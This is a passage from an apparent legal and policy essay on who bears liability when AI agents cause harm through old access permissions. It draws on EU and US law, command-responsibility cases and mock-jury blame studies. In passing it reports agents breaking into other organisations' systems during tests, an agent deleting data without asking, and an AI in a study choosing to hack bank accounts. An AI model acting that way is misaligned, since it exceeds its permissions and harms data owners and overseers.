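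Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. If a failure traces to an old access decision, a company would also need to know who granted each permission and why, which a log of the final task might not record.

### European investigations and insurers

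The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got into other organisations' systems during tests. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers such tests. A fine would not compensate the affected organisations, which would have to bring their own claims.

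In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from policies, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI for use from January 2026. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London, however, began selling cover for losses caused by faulty AI tools.

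Insurance exclusions matter most when the party at fault is small. A court can order a deployer to pay for an old access mistake, but the victim may collect little if the deployer has no insurance for it. Colorado's law expressly allows companies to insure against their share. The EU directive requires the Commission to include the availability of product liability insurance in its periodic reviews.

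### After a party loses control

A company may sell a product with broad access built in and later lose the ability to change it, or an engineer may grant access and then leave. The EU directive, Colorado's act and Florida's product law treat these situations differently.

| Law | Does a party that has lost control still owe anything? | Does the victim lose out if that party can't pay? |
|---|---|---|
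| EU directive | A maker does, for defects that arose while it had control, usually for up to ten years. An engineer who only set the access isn't covered | Not if another liable company can pay |
| Colorado's act | A developer does for uses it intended or configured, but not if an unaffiliated company changed the intended use | Often, unless existing law lets the victim collect from the others |
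| Florida product law | A maker does if its product was defective, unless a later event counts as a superseding cause | Yes, because each party owes only its own share |

The EU rule is the best suited to old decisions because it ties a maker's continuing responsibility to its power to fix the product. This gives a vendor that can still narrow a token's permissions good reason to do so. A maker could limit its liability by giving up the ability to update its product, but it would remain liable for defects that already existed, and few cloud vendors could run a service without updating it.

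The hypothetical retailer whose agent deleted its contracts would probably bear the loss itself under any of these laws. In the EU, the obstacle would be that the retailer is a business claiming for business data. In Colorado, it would be that the deletion was not a decision about a person. In Florida, the retailer would have to find a defect in someone else's product, get around the economic loss rule and persuade a jury that it was no more than half at fault, although its own engineer chose the role and its own operator connected the agent.

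## Command responsibility: the duties of those in charge

Under the EU's new rules, a maker stays responsible for a product as long as the maker can still fix it. Military courts have applied a similar idea to people since the 1940s. Under command responsibility, a court can convict a superior for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, even if the superior did not order or take part in them. The idea is relevant to access failures because managers often could have intervened, even though they neither set the agent's access nor ran the agent.

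### Yamashita's trial

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japan's army in the Philippines from October 1944, while troops there murdered tens of thousands of civilians. After he surrendered in September 1945, an American military commission sentenced him to death. Prosecutors had charged him with failing to control his troops, so they did not have to show that he ordered any of the killings.

The US Supreme Court refused to intervene, by six votes to two. Chief Justice Stone's majority opinion in *In re Yamashita* (1946) held that a commander must take "such appropriate measures as are within his power" to control his troops. The majority considered whether the commission had lawful authority and whether the charge described a real offence, but did not weigh the evidence.

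Justice Frank Murphy dissented because the charge did not allege that Yamashita even knew about the crimes. American forces had spent months destroying Yamashita's communications, and Murphy thought it unjust to then punish him for losing control of his troops. Justice Wiley Rutledge objected mainly to the trial's procedure, including its use of hearsay. A week later, Murphy dissented again in *Application of Homma* (1946), a U.S. Supreme Court case about another Japanese general, and warned that the precedent "can be turned against others". The U.S. Army hanged Yamashita on 23 February.

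The case is still controversial. In *World War II Trials*, the military lawyer W. Hays Parks attributes this partly to the commission's "ill-worded opinion". The commission never made clear whether it thought Yamashita had known about the crimes or only that he should have.

Murphy's point about control also applies to the engineer at the hypothetical retailer. If the company removed her rights over the copying account when she changed teams, it can't fairly blame her for not closing the account later. It can still ask why she didn't close it or warn anyone before she changed teams.

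### What a superior must control and know

The modern test comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court. In 1998 its judges ruled on four men accused over the Čelebići prison camp, where Bosnian forces had tortured and killed Serb detainees. To convict someone as a superior, prosecutors had to prove three things:

- The accused had effective control over the people who committed the crime.
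- The accused knew, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit it or had done so.
- The accused failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish them.

Effective control is the practical power to prevent or punish what subordinates do, and a title is not enough to prove it. The judges convicted Zdravko Mucić as a superior because he had in fact run the camp. They convicted his deputy, Hazim Delić, only of crimes he had committed himself. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, a senior figure in the area, because prosecutors had not shown that he controlled the camp. By the same test, the person in charge of an agent's access is whoever can actually withdraw it, whatever their job title.

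In 2001, the ICTY's appeal judges ruled that a superior had "reason to know" only if available information gave notice of possible crimes, such as a report that certain soldiers were violent. The superior need not have read the report, but had no general duty to look for such information.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets different standards for military commanders and civilian superiors. A commander is liable if, given the circumstances, he "should have known" about his subordinates' crimes. A civilian superior is liable only if she knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, and only if they concerned activities within her effective responsibility and control. The civilian standard would work badly for access decisions, because a manager could avoid liability by never asking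 for a list of accounts.

Article 28 also requires the crimes to be "a result of" the superior's failure to exercise control properly. The required link is looser than this wording suggests, because nobody can be sure what troops would have done under a better commander. Judge Steiner thought it was enough to show a high probability that proper control would have prevented the crimes or changed how the troops committed them (*Separate Opinion of Judge Sylvia Steiner*, 2016).

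### Bemba's conviction and acquittal

Steiner was writing about Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who was president of the Movement for the Liberation of Congo (MLC) and commander-in-chief of its army, according to the ICC's *Trial Judgment in the Case of the Prosecutor V. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2016). In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to support its president, and over the next five months they murdered, raped and looted. Lawdragon (2016) reports that the ICC's trial judges convicted Bemba unanimously in March 2016. They later sentenced him to 18 years.

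The ICC's appeal judgment (2018) lists eight measures Bemba took in response to the allegations, including an inquiry, a speech to the troops, a court-martial and a letter to the UN's representative. The trial judges had found them all inadequate. The first inquiry ignored reports of rape and led to the trial of only seven soldiers, for looting minor items and small sums of money. A later commission also dealt only with looting, and all its members were MLC officials. The judges concluded that Bemba had mainly wanted to protect the MLC's image. They listed six other steps he could have taken, such as better training, clearer orders and keeping the troops away from civilians, and added that he could have withdrawn the troops.

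In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority ruled that many of the crimes were outside the charges, which left one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. It found serious errors in how the trial judges had assessed his response to these remaining crimes.

Bemba argued that the trial judges had drawn up their list with hindsight and never let him explain why the steps on it were impractical. For example, his troops belonged to a larger force, so moving them could have exposed them to fire from their own side. The majority agreed that judges must not use hindsight, and said that listing the crimes alongside things the commander might have done does not prove that he acted unreasonably at the time. The majority also thought the trial judges had overlooked how hard it was to investigate crimes as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign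 country.

In another passage, reprinted in *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018), the majority held that a court can't fault a commander's measures "merely because of shortfalls in their execution", since he has to let an independent inquiry work without interference. A court could hold the inquiry's failings against him only if it found that they were serious, that he knew about them, and that he had the power and authority to correct them.

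The two dissenting judges would have confirmed the conviction. An expert contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* complains that the majority set the bar "quite low" for a duty to take "all" necessary and reasonable measures. The majority was right about hindsight and poor execution, but its reasoning is weaker on what the inquiries were set up to do. Limiting a commission to looting when there are reports of rape is a decision made at the start, so criticising it doesn't require hindsight.

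Companies could use the same distinction for access reviews. Suppose the retailer's chief information security officer orders a review and the reviewers miss the copying account. She is at fault if she told them to check only accounts created that year, or if she learned that they had skipped the storage system and did nothing, but not just because they missed the account. Distance would be a poor excuse for her, because she can withdraw a role without sending investigators across a border.

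### A commander who arrives later

Amir Kubura became acting commander of a Bosnian army brigade on 1 April 1993. Prosecutors charged him over several earlier crimes, including killings by its soldiers at Dusina on 26 January. They argued that he knew or had reason to know of them and had a duty to punish the soldiers once he took over. The ICTY's appeal judges ruled by three votes to two that he could not be liable for crimes committed before he took command (*Decision on Interlocutory Appeal Challenging Jurisdiction in Relation to Command Responsibility*, 2003, usually called *Hadžihasanović* after one of Kubura's co-defendants).

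The majority found no case, military manual or state practice that clearly supported the charge. It pointed out that Article 28 refers to forces that "were committing or about to commit" crimes, which seems to exclude crimes already over. Any doubt had to favour the accused, because a court may not punish someone for an offence that was not clearly established at the time. The majority accepted that preventing crimes and punishing them are separate duties, but held that both last only as long as the command.

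The dissenters thought this left a gap. *Partial Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* gives the example of soldiers who commit a crime one day before a new commander arrives and all the previous commanders disappear. Responsibility for punishing the crime could then "fall between two stools". Reports of a crime might also reach only the new commander, so the old one would never have had a chance to act. Hunt stressed that superiors answer for their own omissions, not for the subordinate's acts (*Separate and Partially Dissenting Opinion of Judge David Hunt*, 2003). On that view, responsibility depends on who was in charge when the information arrived. Hunt thought no commander could believe he was free to ignore a massacre because his men had committed it a week before he took over.

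Even Hadžihasanović's lawyers had accepted that a new commander "cannot turn a blind eye", although they said doing so would be an offence other than command responsibility. Shahabuddeen noted that they hadn't explained which one. In 2008 the ICTY's appeal judges returned to the issue in Naser Orić's case. Three of the five thought the 2003 ruling was wrong, but the court left it in place because it could decide the case without overturning it.

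When a company is deciding what a new manager has to do, the dissenters' view is better, because somebody has to deal with a problem that the last manager left behind, and only the new one can. The majority's best argument, that courts shouldn't invent crimes after the fact, doesn't apply there.

The ruling also gives a new manager only limited protection, because it covers crimes that were finished before Kubura arrived. He faced another charge, over cruel treatment of prisoners that began in January and continued after he took command, and the ruling did not excuse him from responsibility for the later part. If an access setting from February lets an agent delete contracts in October, the harm happens in October, when a manager who took over in June is already in charge.

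The ruling would matter when a new manager discovers harm that happened before they started. Anthropic didn't find its January 2026 incident until August. If a new head of testing had started in June, nobody could have blamed them for the break-in, but on the dissenters' view they would have been to blame if they had covered it up.

### A company president and an inherited system

American food law is much stricter with people who inherit a problem. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about unsanitary conditions, including signs of rodents, at a warehouse in Philadelphia. In late 1971 its inspectors found rodents at another warehouse, in Baltimore. When they returned in March 1972, the Baltimore warehouse was cleaner but still had rodents and contaminated food. Park testified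 that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could not have done anything more constructive. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. In *United States v. Park*, Chief Justice Burger (1975) wrote that prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he knew he was doing wrong. Executives with that authority must look for violations and set up measures to prevent them. They can defend themselves by showing that they were "powerless" to do either. Burger doubted that this defense would have helped Park, because even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still have been able to deal with basic hygiene in 16 warehouses.

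The prosecutor reminded the jury that the sanitation system Park inherited as president "had been set up long before he got there", but also that Park had accepted that changing it was his responsibility. The system had then failed three times in two years. The letter about Philadelphia mattered because it gave Park notice, well before anyone inspected Baltimore, that he couldn't rely on the system.

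Justice Potter Stewart dissented, joined by two others. He agreed that executives have a duty of care, but thought the trial judge had told the jury little more than to convict Park if it found him responsible. Stewart thought jurors should have to find at least ordinary negligence before convicting, since a second offence could mean three years in prison.

Park was convicted after delegating the problem, while Bemba was acquitted even though the inquiries he set up were weak. One reason to accept both results is that Park faced a penalty of $250 and Bemba faced 18 years in prison, and a strict standard is easier to defend when the penalty is small. A company that wants to hold managers to Park's standard for forgotten accounts should therefore keep the consequences mild, such as a lower bonus.

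American courts have mostly confined the doctrine to laws that protect public health and welfare, and no equivalent statute covers an agent's access. Under a similar law for self-driving tests, prosecutors in the Tempe case could have charged a senior Uber manager as well as Vasquez, without showing that the manager knew anything about her in particular. Uber's managers knew that operators were using their phones, and they could have put a second operator back in the car.

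### Inheriting a bad access setting

Suppose a new manager took over the retailer's storage in June, four months before the agent deleted the contracts. She had the power to close the copying account, but nobody told her the account existed. None of these laws applies to the deletion, which was neither a war crime nor a food violation. Applying their standards of knowledge to her would still lead to different conclusions, depending on what else she had been told.

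| Standard | No report about the account | A report arrives in August, but she doesn't read it | She reads the report and ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICTY: knew or had reason to know | Not responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Rome Statute, military: should have known | Responsible if a careful manager would have checked by October | Responsible | Responsible |
| Rome Statute, civilian: knew or consciously disregarded clear information | Not responsible | Probably not responsible | Responsible |
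| *Park*: had authority to prevent or correct | Probably responsible, unless she was powerless to find it | Responsible | Responsible |

The military standard in the Rome Statute seems the fairest of these for access decisions. Under it, a new manager would have time to find out what she has taken over, but not asking would be no excuse. How much time is reasonable depends on the size of the job. Listing the accounts that can delete company records might take a day at a small firm and months at a large one. She could start with the accounts whose owners have left.

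Command responsibility depends on who was in control when the crime happened, and the engineer who moved on in May no longer had any control by October. If the new manager also had no reason to know about the account, neither of them is responsible under the ICTY's test, leaving much the same gap that Shahabuddeen feared. A company can close this gap with a handover in which the person leaving lists what each account can do and the successor signs for it. This gives the engineer a duty she can perform while she still knows what the accounts do, and the successor can't later say that nobody told her.

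### The embassy in Belgrade

Around midnight on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which its crew believed was a Yugoslav military procurement office. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured about 20 people.

The US government explained the mistake to China in *Oral Presentation by Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering on June 17* (Pickering, 1999). By its account, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had the procurement office's street address but not its coordinates. An intelligence officer estimated the office's position by comparing house numbers on parallel streets, which gives only an approximate location. The estimated position was about 300 metres off, at the embassy.

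Staff then checked the target against databases of places the military should not bomb. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases still showed it at its old site. American officials had visited the new building, its address was in the phone book, and a 1997 report gave it correctly, but nobody had entered it in the databases. The outdated record did no harm for about three years, until someone aimed at the new site by mistake. The retailer's role became dangerous in a similar way when the legal department moved its contracts into the storage.

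Pickering said that accurate databases would have exposed the targeting error. Updating them had routinely been a low priority, especially for places nobody intended to attack. The checks also depended on one another, like UniSuper's layers of protection. The list of protected sites repeated the error in the target database, and one military review compared the target's coordinates only with information from that same database. One intelligence officer suspected it was the wrong building, but missed phone calls and a lack of follow-up kept the warning from senior officers.

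A committee reviewing the NATO campaign for the ICTY's prosecutor concluded that the aircrew bore no responsibility, because others had given them the wrong target. The committee also considered it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had misinformed them. It recommended against investigating the bombing. In June 2000 the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, decided not to investigate any part of the campaign, according to the ICTY's *Prosecutor's Report on the Nato Bombing Campaign* (2000).

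The committee's reasoning about the leaders is sound for this target, but it doesn't address who let the databases decay. Hess (2000) reports in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* that two months before the bombing, CIA director George Tenet warned in a secret document that intelligence databases needed to be ready for daily military use. This shows that Tenet knew of the weakness before the attack and was trying to fix it, but two months is not long to correct records for cities all over the world. Those who gave maintaining the databases a low priority in earlier years may deserve more of the blame.

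In April 2000, the CIA dismissed one mid-level employee over the bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade and gave six others, including a senior officer and four managers, penalties such as warnings and letters of reprimand. Swan's *CIA-Embassy* (2000) reports that these penalties also barred them from raises or promotions for a year. The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing* reports that Tenet praised an official who had raised concerns about the target. A lawyer for one of the reprimanded men called them scapegoats for a faulty system. The Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable* (2001) reports that another officer, suing under the pseudonym "Mitford", claimed his boss could have prevented the bombing by consulting people who knew Belgrade.

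The scapegoat complaint is only partly convincing, since five of the seven people punished were managers or more senior. But only people at the CIA were punished, although the Defense Department had also relied on the faulty databases and missed the error in its reviews. The United States agreed to pay $28 million to China for the damage and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, which it could do without first proving that any individual was at fault.

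### Treating an agent as a subordinate

Command responsibility would have been hard to apply in Belgrade even if the leaders had known more, because no subordinate seems to have committed a crime. The officer who misplaced the target made a mistake. The same obstacle arises with AI agents. Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, such as an intention to cause harm. The law does not recognise one in software, so however badly an agent behaves, its superior has no subordinate's crime to answer for.

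Scholars have argued for years about who is responsible for the actions of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), argued that nobody could fairly be blamed if such a weapon committed a war crime. Its programmers couldn't predict what it would do, its commander didn't choose the target, and punishing a machine is meaningless. Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion in *Mind the Gap* (2015), partly because command responsibility requires a subordinate who can commit a crime. Both wanted to keep such weapons out of war.

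Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, replied to such critics in 2013 that a human still decides to use the weapon. A commander who sends one into a town knowing it can't tell civilians from soldiers is directly responsible for that decision, so nobody needs to treat the weapon as a subordinate. Peter Margulies, a law professor, proposed in 2017 that commanders should answer for autonomous weapons much as they do for troops, and should have to keep assessing the weapon and limit where and how long it operates. Rebecca Crootof, another law professor, argued in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious harm caused by these weapons even if no individual is guilty.

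Schmitt's answer works when the danger was foreseeable, but it leaves Sparrow's problem unsolved when a carefully tested weapon does something nobody expected. For office agents, most cases are probably foreseeable, given how often agents overstepped in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The gap also matters less in civil law, where a victim doesn't have to prove a crime.

The duties of command responsibility largely carry over to a manager of AI agents. She should find out what her agents can reach, watch what they do, and act when something looks wrong. She can often revoke an agent's token in seconds, which is easier than disarming a distant battalion. The duty to punish subordinates doesn't carry over, because an agent has no career or freedom to lose. The nearest equivalents are withdrawing its access, investigating what happened and telling the people it harmed. Supervision also matters more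 for agents, because they have no legal duties, whereas a soldier must refuse a plainly criminal order and may report it.

Under command responsibility, blaming one person does not reduce the blame on another. The ICTY's statute provides that a subordinate's crime "does not relieve his superior" of responsibility, and Shahabuddeen noted that several superiors can be responsible for the same crime. Convicting Mucić as commander of the Čelebići camp did not lessen the guilt of the guards who tortured prisoners. In the Florida case against Tesla, by contrast, the jury divided fault by percentage, so a larger share for the driver meant a smaller share for the company.

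The military approach is often more accurate for judging conduct. If the retailer's operator failed to check the role and her manager ignored a report about it, the manager's failure doesn't make the operator's any less serious. But the approach doesn't settle how to divide the damages. If an agent destroys $100,000 worth of goods, a court can find three people fully at fault, but it still has to decide how much each should pay.

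## Experiments on how people divide blame

The Miami jury assigned George McGee and Tesla each a percentage of the fault. An AI agent can't be assigned a percentage, but jurors may blame it anyway, and its share then has to be assigned to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested who receives that share, using a deletion much like the ones at PocketOS and the hypothetical retailer. Other psychologists have tested whether people blame whoever acted early or whoever acted late, though not with a permission granted months before the failure.

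### A deletion on a shared server

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors. Each read two of four short cases in which someone lost $100,000 after they, or someone they dealt with, used generative AI. The cases included a fake kidnapping call, a weight-loss plan and a leaked manuscript.

In the data-loss case, Mr V, who runs an online electronics store, persuades his neighbour Mr U, who owns a restaurant, to share a web server. V sets up and manages an account with a shared password, and stores both businesses' data there without labelling whose is whose. The server company emails him twice to recommend labels and its free backups, but he ignores the advice. U later gives the password to an AI system and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning V's data. The AI finds that the server is full. Because restaurants have to resolve delivery complaints within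 two days, the AI assumes that order data more than a week old is irrelevant and deletes it without asking. Most of the data belongs to V, who sues U and the company that built and runs the AI.

The researchers first taught participants a simplified legal test of fault. Someone is at fault if they took less care than a reasonable person would, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. Participants then divided the fault three times. In the first round, they could assign it to the victim, the user, the AI company or the AI itself. Before the second, the researchers explained that an AI can't legally bear fault and removed it from the list. In the third, participants learned how their percentages would translate into money, and a calculator showed what each party would owe.

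### Where the AI's share went

About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. In the data-loss case, 37% of answers did. One participant gave the AI 65% "because it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no separate reason to blame the company. People who thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel were hardly more likely to blame the AI, so blaming it doesn't seem to require thinking of it as a person.

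Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for what happens when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the AI company. In the manuscript case, three participants began with the same division: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their second answers differed:

| What the participant did | Victim | AI company | User | Leakage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
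| Gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | No |
| Raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | Only if the company should have taken the whole share |
| Raised the victim's and user's shares by more than that | 25% | 30% | 45% | Yes |

Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%) if we assume the company should take the AI's whole share, and in 26 of 95 (27%) if raising everyone's share in proportion is acceptable.

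The 27% figure is better evidence that people changed their minds about the victim or the user, because the 73% includes participants who kept the same view of how the three remaining parties compared. Even the 27% may be somewhat too high. The researchers removed the AI from everyone's list, so there was no comparison group to show how much answers change when people divide the fault again with the AI still included.

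A proportional increase can still cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose a juror assigns the victim 45% of the fault for a $100,000 loss, the AI company 20%, the user 15% and the AI 20%. If the company takes the AI's share, the victim can recover $55,000. If the victim, company and user split the AI's share in proportion to their own, the victim's share rises to 56%, and the victim gets nothing under Florida's current rule.

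The researchers told participants that the AI couldn't bear fault, but didn't say who should answer for what it did. A judge could tell jurors to treat the AI's conduct as the company's own, much as an employer answers for an employee's carelessness. Nguyen and colleagues discuss this approach without committing to it. It seems the most direct way to stop leakage, and researchers could easily test it by adding one sentence to the instructions.

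### When jurors know what their percentages will cost

About two-thirds of participants learned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that gives victims nothing if they bear at least 50% of the fault. The rest learned rules under which payments change gradually. The researchers expected some people to adjust their percentages to get the victim more money, but few did. Only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) in the threshold group crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the gradual group. None of the four threshold rules had a clear effect alone. Together they raised the proportion of answers on the victim's side of a threshold by 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 7.6.

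The people who crossed a threshold didn't mention the rule in their explanations. One lowered V's fault in the data-loss case from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. That change would have raised V's compensation from nothing to $51,000. Another raised the AI company's fault in the manuscript case from 10% to 51% by assuming that the company had led the user to think the manuscript would be safe, which the case didn't say.

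Nguyen and colleagues propose that legislators adopt joint and several liability for companies and users that carelessly deploy or use generative AI. If a jury moved the AI's share of the blame to a restaurant owner with no money, the victim could collect that share from the AI company, provided the company was also at fault. The researchers acknowledge that this wouldn't help when blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

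They also argue that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault for an AI company just to get the victim paid. Their evidence for this is thin because they never told participants which parties could afford to pay, whereas a real juror can guess that an AI company is richer than a restaurant owner. They cite a 2012 study of real cases by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states where doing so would end the claim. That comparison can't prove the rule caused the difference, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the mock jurors.

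All the participants had university degrees and had passed a reading test. They judged alone from a single paragraph, without hearing lawyers or discussing the case with other jurors, who might have talked them out of blaming the victim. The researchers also told them which parties had a duty to prevent the harm, which lawyers would argue over in a real trial. Participants were told that V had a duty because he had promised to manage the server properly, and that the AI company had no duty to check who owned the data.

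For old access decisions, the bigger difficulty is that V both set up the access and suffered the loss, whereas in most access cases an employee sets it up and someone else bears the loss. Participants gave V an average of 41% of the fault once the AI was removed from the list, but they may have been blaming him more for the missing backups than for the shared password.

### Adding a developer who acted earlier

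In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested cases in which the victim did not make the early decision. They ran five online studies in Britain and the United States, one with 50 participants and the others with about 160 each. In the basic story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack into bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100, so blaming one party more didn't force them to blame another less.

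In the smallest study, participants rated Brown at 42 as a cause and the AI at 80. Another study varied how much Brown left the AI to decide. When he explicitly told the AI to hack the bank, participants rated him at 82 and the AI at 62. When the AI chose the method, they rated him at 51 and the AI at about 80. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no difference. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked Brown for money and he decided to hack the bank, participants rated him at 93 and the AI at 27. People judged the human more harshly than the AI for the same act.

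The fourth study is the closest to a case involving an old access decision. Its story added that the developer had not done enough security testing before release, and that experts thought the developer could have anticipated the failure with proper tests. The table compares its average ratings with those from the earlier version, in which the AI also chose the method but the story didn't mention a developer.

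| Party | Cause, no developer | Cause, with developer | Blame, no developer | Blame, with developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | – | 82 | – | 82 |
| AI | 80 | 73 | 74 | 68 |
| User | 51 | 38 | 50 | 36 |

The developer acted first and was furthest from the hacking, yet participants blamed it more than anyone else. Adding the developer significantly reduced ratings of the user but not of the AI. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human party changes how people judge other humans, but not how they judge the AI.

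The results don't fully support that conclusion. The AI's ratings also fell by five or six points, and a test found no reliable difference between that drop and the user's. The two sets of ratings also came from different people reading slightly different stories. The new story said that Brown had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have made him look worse, but it no longer explained that he wanted the money for a political campaign.

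Another possibility is that people judge the user more leniently whenever a story has more parties. In the fifth study, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, although his actions were the same. A failure that involves as many parties as the one at PocketOS could therefore make each person look less responsible.

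In another version of the fourth study's story, Brown ordered the hacking, and the developer had found the danger in testing but released the AI anyway. The developer's presence in this version hardly changed how much people blamed Brown. Another party's earlier mistake does little to reduce the blame on someone who clearly meant to do harm.

### Early acts and late acts

In the AI studies, each party had done something different, so timing was never the only difference between them. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, tested what happens when two people do the same thing at different times. They gave each of 2,022 people recruited online one version of a story about two employees, Alice and Zoe. In the story, nobody knows that the company's central computer sends an empty email to a nonexistent address when both employees are logged in at once.

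Participants were more likely to name one person as the only cause of the email when that person logged in last, even though both logins were needed. When the two logged in together, 81.5% of participants said both had caused the email. When one logged in half an hour after the other, about 44% named only the later person and about 40% named both.

In another version, company policy allowed only Alice to log in during the morning, so that someone would always be free to answer the phone. Zoe broke the policy by logging in at 9:00, and Alice logged in at 9:30 as allowed. Now 62.7% named Zoe alone, although she had acted first and the policy had nothing to do with emails. Only 14.7% named Alice alone.

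In some versions the computer deleted emails with important customer information. If nobody had broken a rule, the deletion made people less willing to name anyone as the cause. When Alice and Zoe logged in together, the share who said neither had caused the result rose from 11% with the harmless email to 43% with the deletion. Reuter and colleagues suggest that people don't like to hold someone responsible for a bad result the person couldn't have foreseen.

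One person's rule-breaking can also make someone else look like less of a cause. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) opens with an 1870 court case in which a man sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could find it, and it injured the child. The court held that the seller had not caused the injury, because the two women had been negligent. In the paper's first experiment, 60 people read about Sue, who always acted in the same innocent way, and Bill, whose behaviour was either innocent or wrong. They saw Sue as less of a cause when Bill had done wrong.

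Kominsky and colleagues explain that when someone breaks a rule, people readily imagine what would have happened if that person had followed it. If another person's act would then have been harmless, that act seems less important. As this explanation predicts, the effect disappears when either act alone would have produced the result. At the retailer, the broad access the engineer had granted would have stayed harmless if the operator had checked the account before connecting the agent. An obvious failure to check could therefore make the engineer's decision seem less important.

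People also consider whether the later party acted freely. Kominsky and colleagues summarise older studies in which people saw the first person as less of a cause when the second acted voluntarily than when the second had no choice. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) illustrates the legal theory behind this with a smoker who throws a lit cigarette into a shrub. People tend to blame the smoker if the wind spreads the fire, but if another person pours petrol on it, they tend to blame that person instead.

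An AI agent falls somewhere between a person who acts deliberately and a natural force such as wind. In Carro and Lagnado's studies, people mostly blamed the user when the AI followed an order and the AI when it chose the method. The PocketOS agent chose its own method, so people may well blame it before they think about who created the token.

Cheung and colleagues studied how people judge two men who act together. In their first study, 90 British participants read that Adam told Ben to attack a woman, who died of her injuries. The participants assigned 58% of the causal responsibility to Ben and 42% to Adam. In a second study with 99 people, some read that she survived the attack but later died in a fall caused by her injured leg. Those participants held both men less responsible for her death but didn't blame them significantly less. In a third study, people were more lenient towards Adam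 only when he hadn't intended her death, whatever Ben intended. An engineer who gives an AI agent broad access almost never intends harm, so she could expect some leniency too.

*Hierarchical causal chaining* (Chomos, 2018), a doctoral dissertation, found similar results in a workplace setting. In it, 528 people judged a top manager and a middle manager who had both contributed to wrongdoing. They tended to hold the manager closer to the wrongdoing more culpable, and whether each manager had a choice and could foresee the result affected their answers most. The results varied widely with participants' attitudes, for example towards big business, so a different jury might judge the same managers differently.

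### The engineer who set the role months ago

None of these experiments tests a permission granted months earlier. Reuter and colleagues put half an hour between the two log-ins, Cheung and colleagues put three days between Adam's instructions and the attack, and the AI studies give no interval. A longer gap could reduce the blame on the engineer who granted the access, because other people have had more chances to notice the problem. It could also increase her blame if people decide that everything began with her. Researchers could test this by describing the same deletion to participants and varying only how long ago the access was granted.

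Existing results suggest that people will usually overlook the retailer's engineer if she broke no rule, because other people acted after her, she couldn't easily have foreseen the deletion, and the agent chose which files to delete. They would be especially likely to overlook her if the operator had ignored an instruction to check the account.

People would be more likely to single out the person who granted the access if she had broken a written access policy and everyone after her had followed the rules. They would also be more likely to blame her if she had ignored a warning about the account, because she could no longer say that the harm was unforeseeable. If an inquiry reported that she had fallen short of a professional standard and could have anticipated the failure, she would closely resemble Carro and Lagnado's developer, whom people blamed heavily.

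These predictions are about how people will assign blame, and some of the habits behind them are poor guides to how people should assign it. Foreseeability and free choice are good reasons to blame someone more, but acting last isn't, because the person who acted earlier may have had more knowledge and time. A later person's carelessness also doesn't excuse an earlier person who should have expected it. Judge Bloom applied much the same principle when she let the jury consider Tesla's design despite McGee's inattention.

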